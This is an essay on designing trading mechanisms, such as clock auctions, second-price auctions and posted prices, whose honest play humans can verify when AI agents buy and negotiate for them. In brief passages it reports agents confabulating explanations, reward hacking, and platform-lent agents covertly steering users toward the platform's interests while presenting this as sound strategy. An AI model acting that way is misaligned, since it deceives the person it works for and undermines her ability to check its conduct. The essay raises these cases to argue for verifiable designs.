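# Designing interaction mechanisms that humans can verify when AI agents trade and negotiate

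## What a person has to check when AI agents trade

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies the rules of exchange, such as who may bid, in what order, who gets the item and what each side pays. Its early theorists used these rules as a metaphor for the whole economy. Leonid Hurwicz, one of the founders, imagined each participant at a console with dials, whose combined settings determined who traded what with whom. Since the 1990s economists have also designed real markets, starting with auctions of radio spectrum and a reform of the clearinghouse that matches American medical graduates with their first jobs. Li (2024), in *Designing Simple Mechanisms*, argues that this work made it urgent to ask whether participants can see for themselves that honesty is in their interest, a question the field had neglected.

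AI agents are software that can search, bargain and pay on someone's behalf. They make a trade harder for the person who pays to check, because she no longer places the bids herself. She learns the result afterwards and has to judge whether the exchange treated her fairly and whether her agent acted well. How much of this she can establish depends heavily on the rules chosen for the exchange.

Agent trading is still small in late 2026. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents pay by card, opened on 13 November to Pro subscribers in the United States, with a security check on every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that AI assistants bring less than 1% of retailers' web traffic and that 23% of adults trust AI to handle transactions for them. Wahba also reports that when Visa sent 22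 agents shopping for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance, 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion.

### Ana's bicycle

Ana wants a used bicycle listed on an online platform and would pay up to $100 for it. She sends an AI agent to buy it, and several other people who want the bicycle send theirs. The seller, Ben, would rather keep it than sell it for less than $60.

Ana is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom an AI agent trades, and the *agent* is the AI system that acts for her. The *operator* is whoever runs the exchange, in this case the platform. The *mechanism* is the set of rules that turns the participants' actions into an allocation (who gets the bicycle) and payments. Ana's *value* is $100, the most she would pay, and only she knows it. The corresponding figure for Ben is his *cost*, $60, the least he would accept. A sale creates a *surplus* of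 $40, her value minus his cost, and the price determines how they split it. At $85, Ana gains $15 and Ben gains $25.

A *strategy* is a plan for what to do in every situation that can arise under the rules. "Bid $100" is a whole strategy if everyone bids once in secret, but if the price moves, a strategy has to cover every price the agent might face. A strategy is *dominant* if it does at least as well as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if honest play, which means acting on one's true value or cost, is dominant for every participant.

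Designers usually want other properties as well. *Efficiency* means that the bicycle ends up with whoever values it most, even if that is Ben. *Voluntary participation* means that nobody who plays honestly ends up worse off than if they had stayed away. *Budget balance* means that the buyers' payments cover what the sellers receive, so the operator never has to put money in. In the strict version, the two sums are equal.

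### The formats

The simplest way to sell the bicycle is at a *posted price*, which does not depend on anything the traders report and which each side accepts or refuses. Ana and Ben would both accept $80. A rival might accept too, and the platform would then need another rule, such as first come, first served.

In a *first-price auction*, everyone bids once in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. If Ana's agent bids her full $100 and wins, she pays exactly what the bicycle is worth to her and gains nothing. To gain anything, her agent has to bid lower, and how much lower depends on its guess about the rivals' bids.

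A *sealed-bid second-price auction* differs only in the payment. The highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. If Ana bids $100 and her strongest rival bids $85, Ana pays $85. The economist William Vickrey proposed this auction in 1961, but Li notes that stamp dealers were using it by 1893.

An *ascending clock auction* reaches much the same result through open bidding. The price rises step by step, each bidder stays or leaves for good, and the last one left wins at the current price. The rival drops out just above $85, and Ana's agent wins at that price. Vickrey regarded the two auctions as logically equivalent, but it is easier to see in the clock auction that honest play is safe. Economists call this property obvious strategy-proofness.

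A *double auction* takes offers from both buyers and sellers. With one buyer and one seller, Ana's agent submits a buying offer *b* and Ben's agent submits a selling offer *s* at the same time. They trade if *b* is at least *s*, at the price α*s* + (1 − α)*b*, where α is a weight between 0 and 1 that the designer sets in advance. If α is one half and the honest offers are $100 and $60, the price is $80. If Ana's agent had offered $70 instead, the price would have been $65, so honesty is not a dominant strategy. The low offer is also risky, because Ben's agent might have asked for $75, which would have prevented the sale. If α is 1, Ben's offer becomes a take-it-or-leave-it price. Larger double auctions pool many buyers and sellers.

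Two formats look more like ordinary bargaining. Under *alternating offers*, the two sides take turns naming a price until one accepts or breaks off. In *free-form negotiation*, the agents write to each other in ordinary language with no set order or vocabulary, as they did when negotiating over employees' second-hand books in Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026).

The technical standards for agent commerce do not specify which of these formats to use. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) sorts the standards by the question each one addresses. The Model Context Protocol lets an agent reach a resource, x402 lets it pay, and ERC-8004 covers whether the agent is who it claims to be and how it has behaved before. The paper's table lists the question of who gets a resource when many agents want it as "not yet answered".

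### Why a bid of $100 is safe in the second-price auction

Suppose the platform sells the bicycle by sealed-bid second-price auction, and let *p* be the highest bid from a rival agent. If Ana's agent wins, she pays *p* and gains 100 − *p* dollars. If it loses, she gains nothing. Here are the results of three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid *p* | Ana's agent bids $90 | Ana's agent bids $100 | Ana's agent bids $110 |
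|---|---|---|---|
| Below $90 | Wins; gain of 100 − *p* | Wins; gain of 100 − *p* | Wins; gain of 100 − *p* |
| Between $90 and $100 | Loses; gain of 0 | Wins; gain of 100 − *p* | Wins; gain of 100 − *p* |
| Between $100 and $110 | Loses; gain of 0 | Loses; gain of 0 | Wins; loss of *p* − 100 |
| Above $110 | Loses; gain of 0 | Loses; gain of 0 | Loses; gain of 0 |

Bidding $100 does no worse than bidding $90 or $110 in any row. Bidding $90 instead changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $90 and $100. If that rival bid is $95, Ana misses a $5 gain because she loses a bicycle she could have bought for $95. Bidding $110 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $100 and $110. If it is $105, her agent wins and she is $5 worse off than if she had not taken part. The ranking also holds if the rival bids exactly $100, because winning and losing are then both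 worth zero to her.

The same reasoning holds for figures other than $90 and $110. Brown University's course notes, *Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auctions* (2025), give the general argument for any value *v*. Ana's bid determines whether she wins, but not what she pays. If the price *p* is below *v*, the most she can gain is *v* − *p*. Any winning bid gains her that amount, and a bid of *v* wins. If *p* is above *v*, her best outcome is to lose, and a bid of *v* loses. Li points out that people who haven't worked through these cases can be tempted to bid above their value because a higher bid raises the chance of winning, but all the extra wins come at prices above that value.

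The proof holds however the rivals bid, whether they are clever, careless or colluding. It assumes that the platform actually charges the second-highest bid and that the bicycle is worth $100 to Ana given her other options. If an identical one goes on sale tomorrow for $70, she has no reason to pay $100 today.

### Four separate checks

On Friday a message reaches Ana: her agent has bought the bicycle for $85. There are four things she might now want to know.

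One thing she has to check is whether honest play was safe under the rules. She can do this before any trade, from the rules alone, as the table above shows. An operator's assurance is a poor substitute, because even a sincere one can be wrong. Li recalls that the American medical match once told students they could safely rank hospitals in their true order when they could not, and that Google wrongly presented its early advertising auction as strategy-proof, citing Nobel Prize-winning theory. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes.

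The evidence for whether the agent played as instructed is what Ana told it and what it then bid. But an agent can follow its instructions and still bid the wrong amount, because it acts on an estimate of her value, which *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) models separately from the value itself. If the agent wrongly estimates Ana's value at $90 and faithfully bids that amount, she loses the bicycle when the strongest rival bids $95. *The Coasean Singularity?*, by Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, traces such errors to two causes: people cannot fully spell out what they want, and agents misread what people do spell out. These errors were common in Visa's trial, where Wahba describes agents that misunderstood preferences or did not ask whether a TV had to work with games.

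Ana may also wonder whether the operator applied the rules. Her agent bid $100 and the platform charged $85. If the second-highest bid was really $70 and the platform made up another at $85, Ana has overpaid by $15, and a platform that takes a commission has earned a little more. She couldn't detect this from her agent's log, which would look the same if the $85 bid were real.

Finally, the result should be within her *mandate*, the recorded limits she sets on what the agent may do. According to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within limits on spending, category or time. Suppose Ana's limits were one bicycle, by Friday, for at most $100 including delivery. If delivery costs $20, the total is $105 and the purchase breaks the mandate, even though the auction was safe, the bid was right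 and the platform was honest.

Ana values the bicycle at $100 and got it for $85, but she can't tell from that result whether her agent and the platform worked as they should. She could have paid the same $85 in a first-price auction, where honest bidding is a mistake, because her agent happened to guess well. A bid of $90 or $110, against her instructions, would also have won at $85, as the first row of the table shows. So would a correct bid on a platform that invents rival bids. Nor can she check the delivery charge or the date from the price. If a rival bids $120 and Ana goes without the bicycle, everything may still have worked as it should. Someone who made thousands of similar purchases could look for patterns in the results, but Ana buys a bicycle only once in several years.

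### When the agent is the better strategist

One could object that Ana doesn't need to follow any of this if her agent understands the rules, and that a design simple enough for her could be a needless restriction. Shahidi and colleagues observe that people hire agents partly because the agents are better at the task. They also expect agents to make it practical to use some mechanisms that have been too demanding for people, such as matching procedures in which each participant ranks a very long list of options.

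An agent can know the best move and still act for someone other than its user. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to users while they are on it. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and well integrated, but it may steer its user towards what suits the platform, and it is harder to inspect. Greater skill makes this worse, because a skilled agent can make the steering look like good strategy.

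The auction format affects how easily a person can detect that her agent has been steered. If Ana finds that her agent bid $80 in a first-price auction, the bid might be shrewd, a misjudgement of her value, or a favour to a rival. To tell which, she would have to know what the agent believed about the other bidders and judge whether that belief was reasonable, which takes nearly as much strategic skill as the agent has. In a second-price auction, her only instruction would have been to bid $100, so she needs no strategic skill to see that $80 is wrong.

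Asking the agent to explain itself is a weak alternative. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents as prone to confabulation, which is stating invented things as fact, and to reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was for. A fluent account of why $80 was the right bid is therefore little evidence that it was. Ana often can't watch the agent at work either. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) points out that agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for human oversight in real time. She therefore has to rely on the rules and the mandate, which she can examine beforehand, and the record, which she can examine afterwards.

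Some of her rivals will have better agents than she does. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Strategy-proof rules reduce that advantage because no agent can get a better result than it would by bidding honestly. A better agent may still find better bicycles or understand better what its user wants.

None of this rules out the demanding mechanisms that Shahidi and colleagues have in mind. Their leading example is deferred acceptance, a matching procedure that is strategy-proof for the side that makes the proposals. An agent for someone on that side could draw up the long ranking, which people find laborious. The person would then check only that a truthful ranking is safe and that the agent's list reflects her tastes.

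## Choosing an order of moves that makes honest play visibly safe

The sealed second-price auction and the ascending clock auction lead to much the same sale. To see that honesty is safe in the sealed auction, Ana needs the table of rival bids or an equivalent argument. She needs much less for the clock auction, because her agent decides in small steps and learns something about the other bidders between them.

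Laboratory bidders also make far fewer mistakes with the clock. Li (2017), in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, gave the difference an exact definition.

### The worst of honesty against the best of departing

The definition uses two ideas from game theory. An *information set* is a group of situations that a player cannot tell apart when her turn comes. When the clock stands at $70 and one rival is still in, Ana's agent doesn't know whether that rival will leave at $72 or at $130, so both situations belong to the same information set. An *earliest point of departure* between two strategies is an information set that play can reach under either strategy and where their actions first differ. Ana's honest strategy is to stay up to $100 and leave above it. A strategy of leaving at $80 matches it at every lower price, so their earliest point of departure comes when the clock reaches $80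 with her agent still in.

A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, at every point where a participant could first depart from it, the worst possible outcome of continuing to follow it is at least as good as the best possible outcome of departing. A mechanism is *obviously strategy-proof* if honest play is obviously dominant for every participant.

In symbols, let *u*(*S*, *r*) be Ana's gain when she follows strategy *S* and *r* stands for everything outside her control, meaning the rivals' behaviour and any lots the platform draws. *S* is dominant in the ordinary sense if, for every alternative *S*′,

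*u*(*S*′, *r*) ≤ *u*(*S*, *r*) for every *r*.

It is obviously dominant if, for every *S*′ and at every earliest point of departure,

max *u*(*S*′, *r*) ≤ min *u*(*S*, *r*),

where the maximum and the minimum each run over every *r* that is still possible at that point. Ordinary dominance has the same *r* on both sides. Ana has to hold the rivals' behaviour fixed, compare her two options, and then start again with the next thing the rivals might do. For obvious dominance she needs only two numbers, the best she could get by departing and the worst she could get by being honest.

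Here are those two numbers for three decisions about the bicycle, which is worth $100 to her.

| Decision | Worst result of honest play | Best result of departing | Does honesty pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock at $70 | Stay, and leave above $100: gain of 0 | Leave now: gain of 0 | Yes |
| Clock at $101 | Leave now: gain of 0 | Stay, and leave later without winning: gain of 0 | Yes |
| Sealed second-price bid | Bid $100: gain of 0 | Bid $110: gain of almost $100 | No |

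At $70, staying can't turn out worse than leaving, because her agent can still leave later and pay nothing. Once the price reaches $101, her agent can only win at a loss, so it has no reason to stay.

The sealed auction has a single information set, the moment of bidding. An honest bid of $100 may lose and gain nothing, while a bid of $110 may win at $20 and gain $80. The honest bid would also have won at $20, but to see this Ana has to compare the two bids against the same rivals, which the worst-against-best comparison does not require. Even a foolish bid of $30 may win at $5, which is better than the worst case of an honest bid.

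A designer can lose obvious dominance without changing who wins or what they pay. Economists usually rely on the *revelation principle*, which lets them replace a mechanism with one in which everyone reports their value and the rules determine the outcome. Li points out that this replacement may not preserve obvious dominance. If the platform replaces its clock auction with a form where bidders enter a maximum price, honesty is still dominant but no longer obviously dominant.

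If Ana delegates by telling her agent once to stay in up to $100 and then looks only at the result, she has in effect filled in that form. A $100 limit can leave her with no bicycle and a $110 limit can get her a cheap one, so the comparison fails for her even though it holds for her agent at every price. The clock still lets her test the instruction by imagining the price at $70 or $101 and asking which move is safe there. She can check the agent's log the same way. For an expensive purchase, the agent could also come back to her as the price rises, but that uses up the attention she hired it to save.

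### Checking without the operator's algorithm

Li's first theorem shows how little a participant needs to know about the rules to recognize that an obviously dominant strategy is dominant. Suppose she knows only the sequences of questions she might face, the answers open to her, and the outcomes that can follow each sequence. She doesn't know how those outcomes depend on other people's moves that she doesn't see. Many mechanisms can fit this partial description, and Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when it is dominant in all of them.

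The partial description of a sealed second-price auction is that Ana submits one bid and then either wins and pays no more than her bid, or loses and pays nothing. A *third-price* auction, in which the highest bidder pays the third-highest bid, also fits that description, but bidding honestly in it can be a mistake. If Ana's rivals bid $105 and $60, she loses with an honest bid of $100, but with a bid of $110 she wins, pays $60 and gains $40. If she knows only the partial description, she can't tell which auction she is in, so she can't conclude that $100 is the right bid.

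In the partial description of the clock, she may stay or leave at each price. If she leaves, she pays nothing. If she stays, she either gets the bicycle at that price or faces a higher one. It is safe to stay at $70 and to leave at $101 however the platform decides when to close the sale, whether by counting rivals, consulting Ben or choosing at random.

The proof shows why the condition cannot be weakened. Suppose that at some point the best result of departing from honest play is better than the worst result of honest play. Li then constructs another mechanism that fits the same partial description, in which honest play leads to its worst result and departing leads to its best. In the bicycle sale, this could be a platform that rejects every bid of exactly $100 and sells for $20 to anyone who bids $110. The participant cannot rule out such a platform from what she knows.

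Li also interprets the theorem to mean that when honesty is obviously dominant, a bidder who misunderstands the hidden part of the rules will still do best by playing honestly, as long as they understand the visible part. This is useful when the bidder is software that may have misread the platform's terms.

The largest practical case is the 2017 auction in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US broadcasting regulator, auctioned $19.8 billion of radio spectrum rights. To free frequencies for wireless internet, the FCC bought broadcast rights from television stations through a *reverse auction*, in which the bidders are sellers and the price falls. The stations that stayed on the air had to fit into fewer channels without interfering with one another. Li describes this problem as a network of up to 3,000 stations with 2.7 million links, each joining two stations that could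 not share a channel. Checking whether a given set of stations fits is computationally hard, so the FCC used a suite of specialised algorithms.

The FCC made each station's owner an opening offer, and the owner could quit or continue. An owner who quit stayed on the air and received nothing. An owner who continued either sold the station's rights at the current price or received a lower offer. Suppose that staying on the air is worth $5 million to the owner. At an offer of $8 million, continuing is safe because the owner can still quit later. At $4 million, continuing can at best lead to another chance to quit, which is no better than quitting now. Li notes that most bidders lacked the computing power to check whether the auction's algorithms were running as intended. They could still see that honest bidding was in their interest without knowing how the FCC set its next offer or decided when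 to close a sale.

Milgrom and Segal's *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* studies a family of falling-price auctions of this kind. The format also protects the winners' privacy, since a station that sells never reveals the lowest price it would have taken. A buyer with a fixed budget can use an extended version. In the paper's simulations of the American auction, one format from the family ran quickly, was highly efficient and kept prices low. The paper's guarantees are for *single-minded* bidders, roughly those with one thing to sell. An owner of several stations might gain by withdrawing one to keep the price of another high.

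The stations also could not infer from obviousness that the auction was being run properly. Honest bidding would have remained their best response even if a faulty or dishonest algorithm had cut their offers too fast. Similarly, a platform that invents rival bids could run Ana's clock up to $99 and take most of her gain. The partial description lets her check her own strategy but not the operator's conduct, although a second theorem of Li's links the two through the promises an operator can make to each participant separately.

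### Personal clocks

Li shows that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism is essentially a *personal-clock auction* in settings where money can change hands and each participant is either in or out. These settings include the sale of a single item, a purchase from competing suppliers, and a group's yes-or-no decision on a shared project.

In a personal-clock auction, each participant repeatedly chooses between a sure thing and a tentative deal. For a buyer, the sure thing is usually to leave with nothing, and the tentative deal is to buy at a price that can only rise. For a seller, the sure thing is to keep the item, and the tentative deal is to sell it at a price that can only fall. The clocks are personal because two buyers may face different prices, and one buyer's price may jump because of what another has just done. Buyers and sellers can take part in the same auction. The operator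 may choose how much to tell participants about the play so far, and may even force someone out, provided that person gets the sure thing.

A participant can look for three fixed requirements in a platform's terms. The price must never improve for someone who waits. Whenever it gets worse, the participant must have a chance to leave. The amount she receives on leaving must be known and must not change.

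Small commercial features can break these conditions. Ana's agent should leave at $101, but if the platform sometimes lowers the price to revive a slow auction, the price might return to $90, where she would gain $10. The best result of staying is then better than the certain zero from leaving. A $5 thank-you credit for anyone who drops out above $110 would also give her agent a reason to stay at $101, at the risk of winning the bicycle for more than it is worth to her.

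*Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2019) corrects one clause of the original definition, which covered the rare case of a participant with several ways to continue. The correction doesn't change which allocations are achievable. According to Li, the ascending auction is the only obviously strategy-proof format for an ordinary sale in which the item must go to the person who values it most and only the winner pays.

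### How far ahead a player has to plan

Obvious dominance requires very little reasoning about other people, but it assumes that a player can plan her own moves without limit. In chess, for example, if White can force a win from some position, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win and no other strategy can do better. Strong players still miss such wins, since finding one may require looking many moves ahead.

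Pycia and Troyan (2023), in *A Theory of Simplicity in Games and Mechanism Design*, grade mechanisms by the player's *planning horizon*, the number *k* of her own future moves that she can plan. At each turn, she plans only that far ahead. The plan passes if its worst result is at least as good as the best result of doing anything else now, no matter what happens beyond the horizon, including what she herself does there.

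With an unlimited horizon, this is Li's standard. With *k* = 1, Pycia and Troyan call a mechanism *one-step simple*. With *k* = 0, where the player can plan only her current move, they call it *strongly obviously strategy-proof*.

The ascending clock is one-step simple. At $70 Ana's agent can plan to stay now and leave at $71. The worst result of that plan is zero, which is no worse than leaving at once. At $71 it makes a new plan to stay now and leave at $72. It keeps postponing its exit this way until the price passes $100, when it leaves, as the honest strategy requires. Pycia and Troyan prove that every personal-clock auction is one-step simple, so a designer in these settings loses nothing by requiring that property.

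With *k* = 0 the clock fails, because at $70 the agent can assume nothing about its own later behaviour. It might stay in until $150 and pay $50 more than the bicycle is worth to Ana, so the worst result of staying is now a loss. Leaving also fails, because staying might win the bicycle at $70 and gain her $30.

A posted price avoids the problem. If the platform offers the bicycle at $80, Ana gains $20 by accepting and nothing by refusing, and she has no later move to get wrong. Pycia and Troyan show that, for a broad range of preferences, every mechanism that passes with *k* = 0 amounts to a sequence of choices of this kind. The operator approaches people one at a time, perhaps with a menu of items and prices, and each person has at most one move that affects their own result. They suggest that this explains why posted prices are popular, and point to eBay, which began as an auction site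 and shifted largely to posted prices during the 2000s.

Someone auditing an AI agent has one decision to check when the agent buys at a posted price, but may have to check as many as a hundred when it bids in a clock auction whose price rises from $1 to $100 in dollar steps. An agent that gets the first ninety-nine right can still lose money by getting the last one wrong.

The simpler format is less efficient. If the platform posts $80 and first asks the rival who values the bicycle at $85, the rival buys it even though Ana values it more. Pycia and Troyan show that with two or more buyers who might each have any of three or more values, no mechanism that passes with *k* = 0 always gives the item to the person who values it most.

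Ferraioli and Ventre (2024), in *An Algorithmic Theory of Simplicity in Mechanism Design*, propose a stricter test, motivated partly by software agents that are badly programmed or cannot compare every strategy. Pycia and Troyan let the player revise her plan at each step, whereas Ferraioli and Ventre hold her to the plan for her next *k* moves and assume that she then does the worst possible thing. In their example, a bidder with a value of $4 plans to stay at $2 and at $3. After those moves she might stay at $5 and lose $1, while leaving at once costs nothing, so even the ascending auction fails. For in-or-out settings, they prove that a mechanism that passes their test can ask each participant at most *k* + 2 questions that bear on its incentives.

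A clock with a few large steps can therefore pass where a clock with many small ones fails. But large steps can't separate two buyers whose values fall between the same two prices. A hard spending limit can also deal with late mistakes. If the platform refuses anything above $100 from Ana's agent, the agent can't go on to bid $150. But setting that limit is a single decision made in advance, and it is as hard as choosing a sealed bid.

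Pycia and Troyan also show that any mechanism meeting one of their standards has an equivalent in which every participant sees all the earlier moves. This matters for audits because an operator doesn't need secrecy to keep honest play simple, though it may have other reasons to hide bids, such as privacy or the fear of collusion.

### Rules that no order of moves can make obvious

Honesty can also be obvious in problems without money, such as when several people want one object each and choose in turn from what remains. Economists call this *serial dictatorship*, and it passes even with *k* = 0, since each person takes their favourite. If people instead hand in ranked lists and the operator works through them in random order, the rule is the same but honesty is no longer obvious. An honest list might bring someone their third choice, while a list with their second choice at the top might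 bring them the second. The designer can fix this by going back to having people choose in turn.

Some rules can't be fixed by changing the order of moves. One is *top trading cycles*, a method for people who each own one object and want to swap. Everyone points to the owner of the object they like best. Whenever the pointing forms a loop, the people in it trade and leave, and the rest start again. Pointing honestly is a dominant strategy, but Li proves that with three or more people no order of questions can make it obviously dominant.

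To prove this, suppose Dara, Eli and Finn each own a bicycle and prefer both of the others' bicycles to their own. One of them has to answer a question about their preferences first. Suppose it is Dara, who likes Eli's bicycle best and Finn's second. If she answers honestly, Eli and Finn may turn out to want each other's bicycles, in which case they swap and she keeps her own. If she names Finn's bicycle instead, and Finn wants hers, she gets Finn's. The best result of lying beats the worst result of honesty, so honesty isn't visibly safe for Dara if she answers first. The same argument applies to Eli and Finn, so no order of questions makes honesty visibly safe for all three.

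Matching students to schools has a similar problem. A matching is *stable* if no student and school would both rather have each other than what they got. Deferred acceptance produces stable matchings. But Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015), in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof*, show that for general preferences no stable mechanism is obviously strategy-proof, even for the side that makes the proposals. In a large market with random preferences, a stable mechanism is very unlikely to be obviously strategy-proof for even most of the market's members.

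They also find exceptions when the schools' priorities are sufficiently aligned. In the extreme case, all schools rank the students in the same order, and the students can choose in that order, as in serial dictatorship. Outside such cases, a student whose agent submits a long ranking for her can't use the step-by-step reasoning that works for a clock auction to confirm that the ranking is safe, so she has to follow the full proof or trust someone who has.

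*Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts* (Panda and Pramanik, 2026) extends the negative results to decisions under uncertainty. A group must choose a plan for each possible future, and its members disagree about what they want and what is likely to happen. Ordinary strategy-proofness allows many rules here, including ones that let different members decide for different futures.

Suppose two business partners use such a rule. Gita chooses what they will buy if demand is high, which she thinks has a 60% chance, and her partner chooses for low demand. Gita's favourite option is worth 1 to her, her second choice 0.9 and her least favourite 0. If she names her favourite, her expected value is 0.6 in the worst case, where her partner picks her least favourite. If she names her second choice, it is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 in the best case, where her partner picks her favourite. Honesty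 is still dominant, because her answer doesn't affect her partner's choice, but it isn't obviously dominant, because its worst case is below the best case of naming her second choice. Panda and Pramanik prove that if the group must adopt any plan that everyone ranks first, the only obviously strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, in which one member decides for every future.

They also review earlier work showing that some voting rules have an obviously strategy-proof form when people vote on a scale and each prefers options nearer to their own ideal point. A large family of rules for dividing up a fixed quantity has one too.

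Many efficient rules fail for the same reason. Someone always has to answer before the other participants' answers are known, and at that moment the mechanism must either guarantee her something or make waiting harmless. But an efficient rule often has to keep everyone's result open until all the information is in. Ferraioli and Ventre describe this restriction in terms of algorithms. When each participant's private information is a single number, obviously strategy-proof mechanisms correspond to *greedy* algorithms, which build a solution by accepting the strongest candidate or rejecting the weakest, one at a time.

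Rejecting the weakest bidder always works when only one bicycle is for sale, because the last bidder left is the one who values it most. It can fail when a child trailer is also for sale. Suppose one buyer wants both items and would pay $100 for them together, another wants only the bicycle and would pay $90, and a third wants only the trailer and would pay $20. Selling the items separately creates $110 of value. But if the prices rise together from zero, the trailer buyer leaves just above $20, and the buyer who wants both items then beats the bicycle buyer's $90. The platform could learn that $90 and $20 together beat $100 only after the trailer buyer has left and can't return.

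### The case for a mechanism that is not simple

Li and Dworczak (2024), in *Are Simple Mechanisms Optimal when Agents are Unsophisticated?*, dispute the assumption made so far that a designer facing unsophisticated participants should want a simple mechanism. A designer who confuses the participants can no longer predict what they will do, but whatever they do, she may get a better result than a simple mechanism would give her.

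The paper's main example is a trading platform, with figures multiplied by 300 here to give round dollar amounts. Trader A values an asset at either $0 or $200, and trader B values it at either $100 or $300. Either can buy one unit from the other, and the platform charges the buyer a $100 fee. In the most profitable obviously strategy-proof mechanism, the platform first asks A to sell at $0 and, if A refuses, asks B to sell at $100. There is no trade if both refuse, which happens when both have their high values. The probability of that is 40%, so the platform earns $60 on average.

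Now the platform adds a third step, in which it asks A to sell at $200 if both traders have refused. A trade now always takes place, and the platform always earns $100. But the choice becomes harder for a trader A who values the asset at nothing. In the two-step version, A should clearly accept the first offer. In the three-step version, refusing might lead to A selling at $200, or to A paying $200, including the fee, to buy an asset from B that is worthless to A. A can't tell whether accepting or refusing is better without guessing B's value.

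This result is correct about the designer's payoff, but it is a poor reason for the trader to welcome the third step. Suppose A's AI agent refuses the first offer and A ends up $200 poorer. Under the two-step rules, the refusal alone would prove that the agent had made a mistake. Under the three-step rules, which earn the platform an extra $40, A can't judge the refusal without some idea of B's likely values, and so is in the same position as Ana after a first-price auction.

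Complexity can also help a designer who has aims other than profit. Li and Dworczak consider one who wants to do the best for the worse-off of two voters choosing among three alternatives. The best obviously strategy-proof rule is dictatorship, and a more complex rule that gives both voters some influence does better. Two people in that position might sensibly accept a rule they can't fully check so that both have a say.

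For the sale of a single item, the simple format does much better. Li and Dworczak show that no complex mechanism can guarantee the seller, however the confused bidders behave, a higher expected payoff than the best obviously strategy-proof auction. But a seller can add an option that sometimes raises their payoff and never lowers it, such as *jump bidding*, which lets a bidder bid above the current clock price. If Ana's agent jumps from $70 to $90 and the strongest rival would have dropped out at $85, she pays $5 more than she had to. The mistake is hard to see because the jump's best case, a $10 gain, is better than the worst case of waiting, which is getting no bicycle. To recognise it, she has to compare the two moves against each thing the rival might have done.

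## Choosing rules that need no guesses about the other traders

In a clock auction, Ana can see that her agent's moves are safe without thinking about what the other bidders want. Many common formats don't allow this, because the right move depends on guesses about the other traders.

### How far a bid depends on an estimate

Suppose Ana also wants a children's bicycle that is worth $60 to her, and the platform sells it by first-price auction. Her agent faces one rival, whose value it believes is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100 (a uniform distribution). It also believes the rival will bid half that value. A bid of *b* dollars then wins with probability *b*/50, so Ana's average gain is (60 − *b*) × *b*/50, which is largest at *b* = 30, half her value. If the rival makes the same calculation about Ana, it will also bid half its value. Each strategy is then the best reply to the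 other, a combination economists call an *equilibrium*.

Now a second rival joins. In the new equilibrium, everyone bids two-thirds of their value. A bid of *b* beats both rivals with probability (*b*/66.7)², and (60 − *b*) × *b*² is largest at *b* = 40, so Ana's best bid has gone up by $10 even though her value hasn't changed.

The range of the rivals' values also matters. If Ana has one rival, whose value could be anything up to $200, and both sides know this, her agent should bid about $32. Bids are then no longer a fixed fraction of values, and the bicycle can go to the person who values it less. For example, a rival who values it at $65 bids about $30 and loses to Ana. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) plots the whole region of values in which this happens.

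A bid of $30 in her agent's log was therefore right against one rival but $10 too low against two, and an agent could always excuse a low bid by giving a low estimate of the number of rivals. In a second-price auction, the log should show $60 in all these cases.

### Wilson's criticism

The calculation above assumes that both bidders know the distribution of values, that each knows the other knows it, and so on without end. Economists call this *common knowledge*. In his 1987 chapter *Game-theoretic analyses of trading processes*, the economist Robert Wilson objected to how freely the field assumed it. He accepted that traders might share knowledge of the rules, since an operator can publish them, but not of one trader's probability estimates about another. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, start from his conclusion: "Only by repeated weakening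 of common knowledge assumptions will the theory approximate reality."

Bergemann and Morris also show how much assumptions about traders' beliefs can distort a design. In some standard models, a bidder's value determines what she believes about her rivals. A seller who knows this link can take all the gains from trade by adding side bets on the rivals' bids. The economist Zvika Neeman showed that this stops working once two people with the same beliefs can have different values. Bergemann and Morris also describe a model in which each bidder gets a noisy hint about the rival's value, as an agent might by searching the rival's past purchases. The textbook result that first-price and second-price auctions earn the seller the same on average fails in this model.

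They answer Wilson formally by no longer tying each value to one belief. A participant may have any value together with any belief about the others, including beliefs about what the others believe. The designer then requires honest play to be optimal for every such combination.

Bergemann and Morris's *Robust mechanism design* identifies conditions under which a much simpler test is equivalent to this requirement. The test is whether a participant who learned everyone else's value, and expected them to report it honestly, would still want to be honest. The two are equivalent when the designer wants one definite outcome for each combination of values, or when money payments are unrestricted. They can differ when payments have to balance. When participants know their own values, as Ana knows what the bicycle is worth to her, a rule under which everyone reports a value passes the simpler test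 exactly when it is strategy-proof.

A strategy-proof rule can still contain estimates. Rules that contain none are called *detail-free*. A first-price auction is detail-free because the operator only has to find the highest bid, but bidders need estimates to choose their bids. A posted price is strategy-proof, but the operator may need an estimate to set it. A bad estimate can make Ana miss a purchase, though her agent's best move stays easy to check.

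More competition can sometimes replace the operator's estimate of bidders' values. A seller in a second-price auction can raise average revenue by setting a minimum bid, but the best minimum depends on the distribution of those values. Suppose two bidders have values uniform on $0 to $100 and the item is worth nothing to the seller. The best minimum is $50, which raises average revenue from $33.3 to $41.7. Adding a third bidder instead of setting a minimum raises it to $50. Hartline presents Jeremy Bulow and Paul Klemperer's general theorem that one more bidder raises average revenue at least as much as the best minimum does, provided bidders' values are drawn independently from the same distribution and that distribution meets a common regularity condition.

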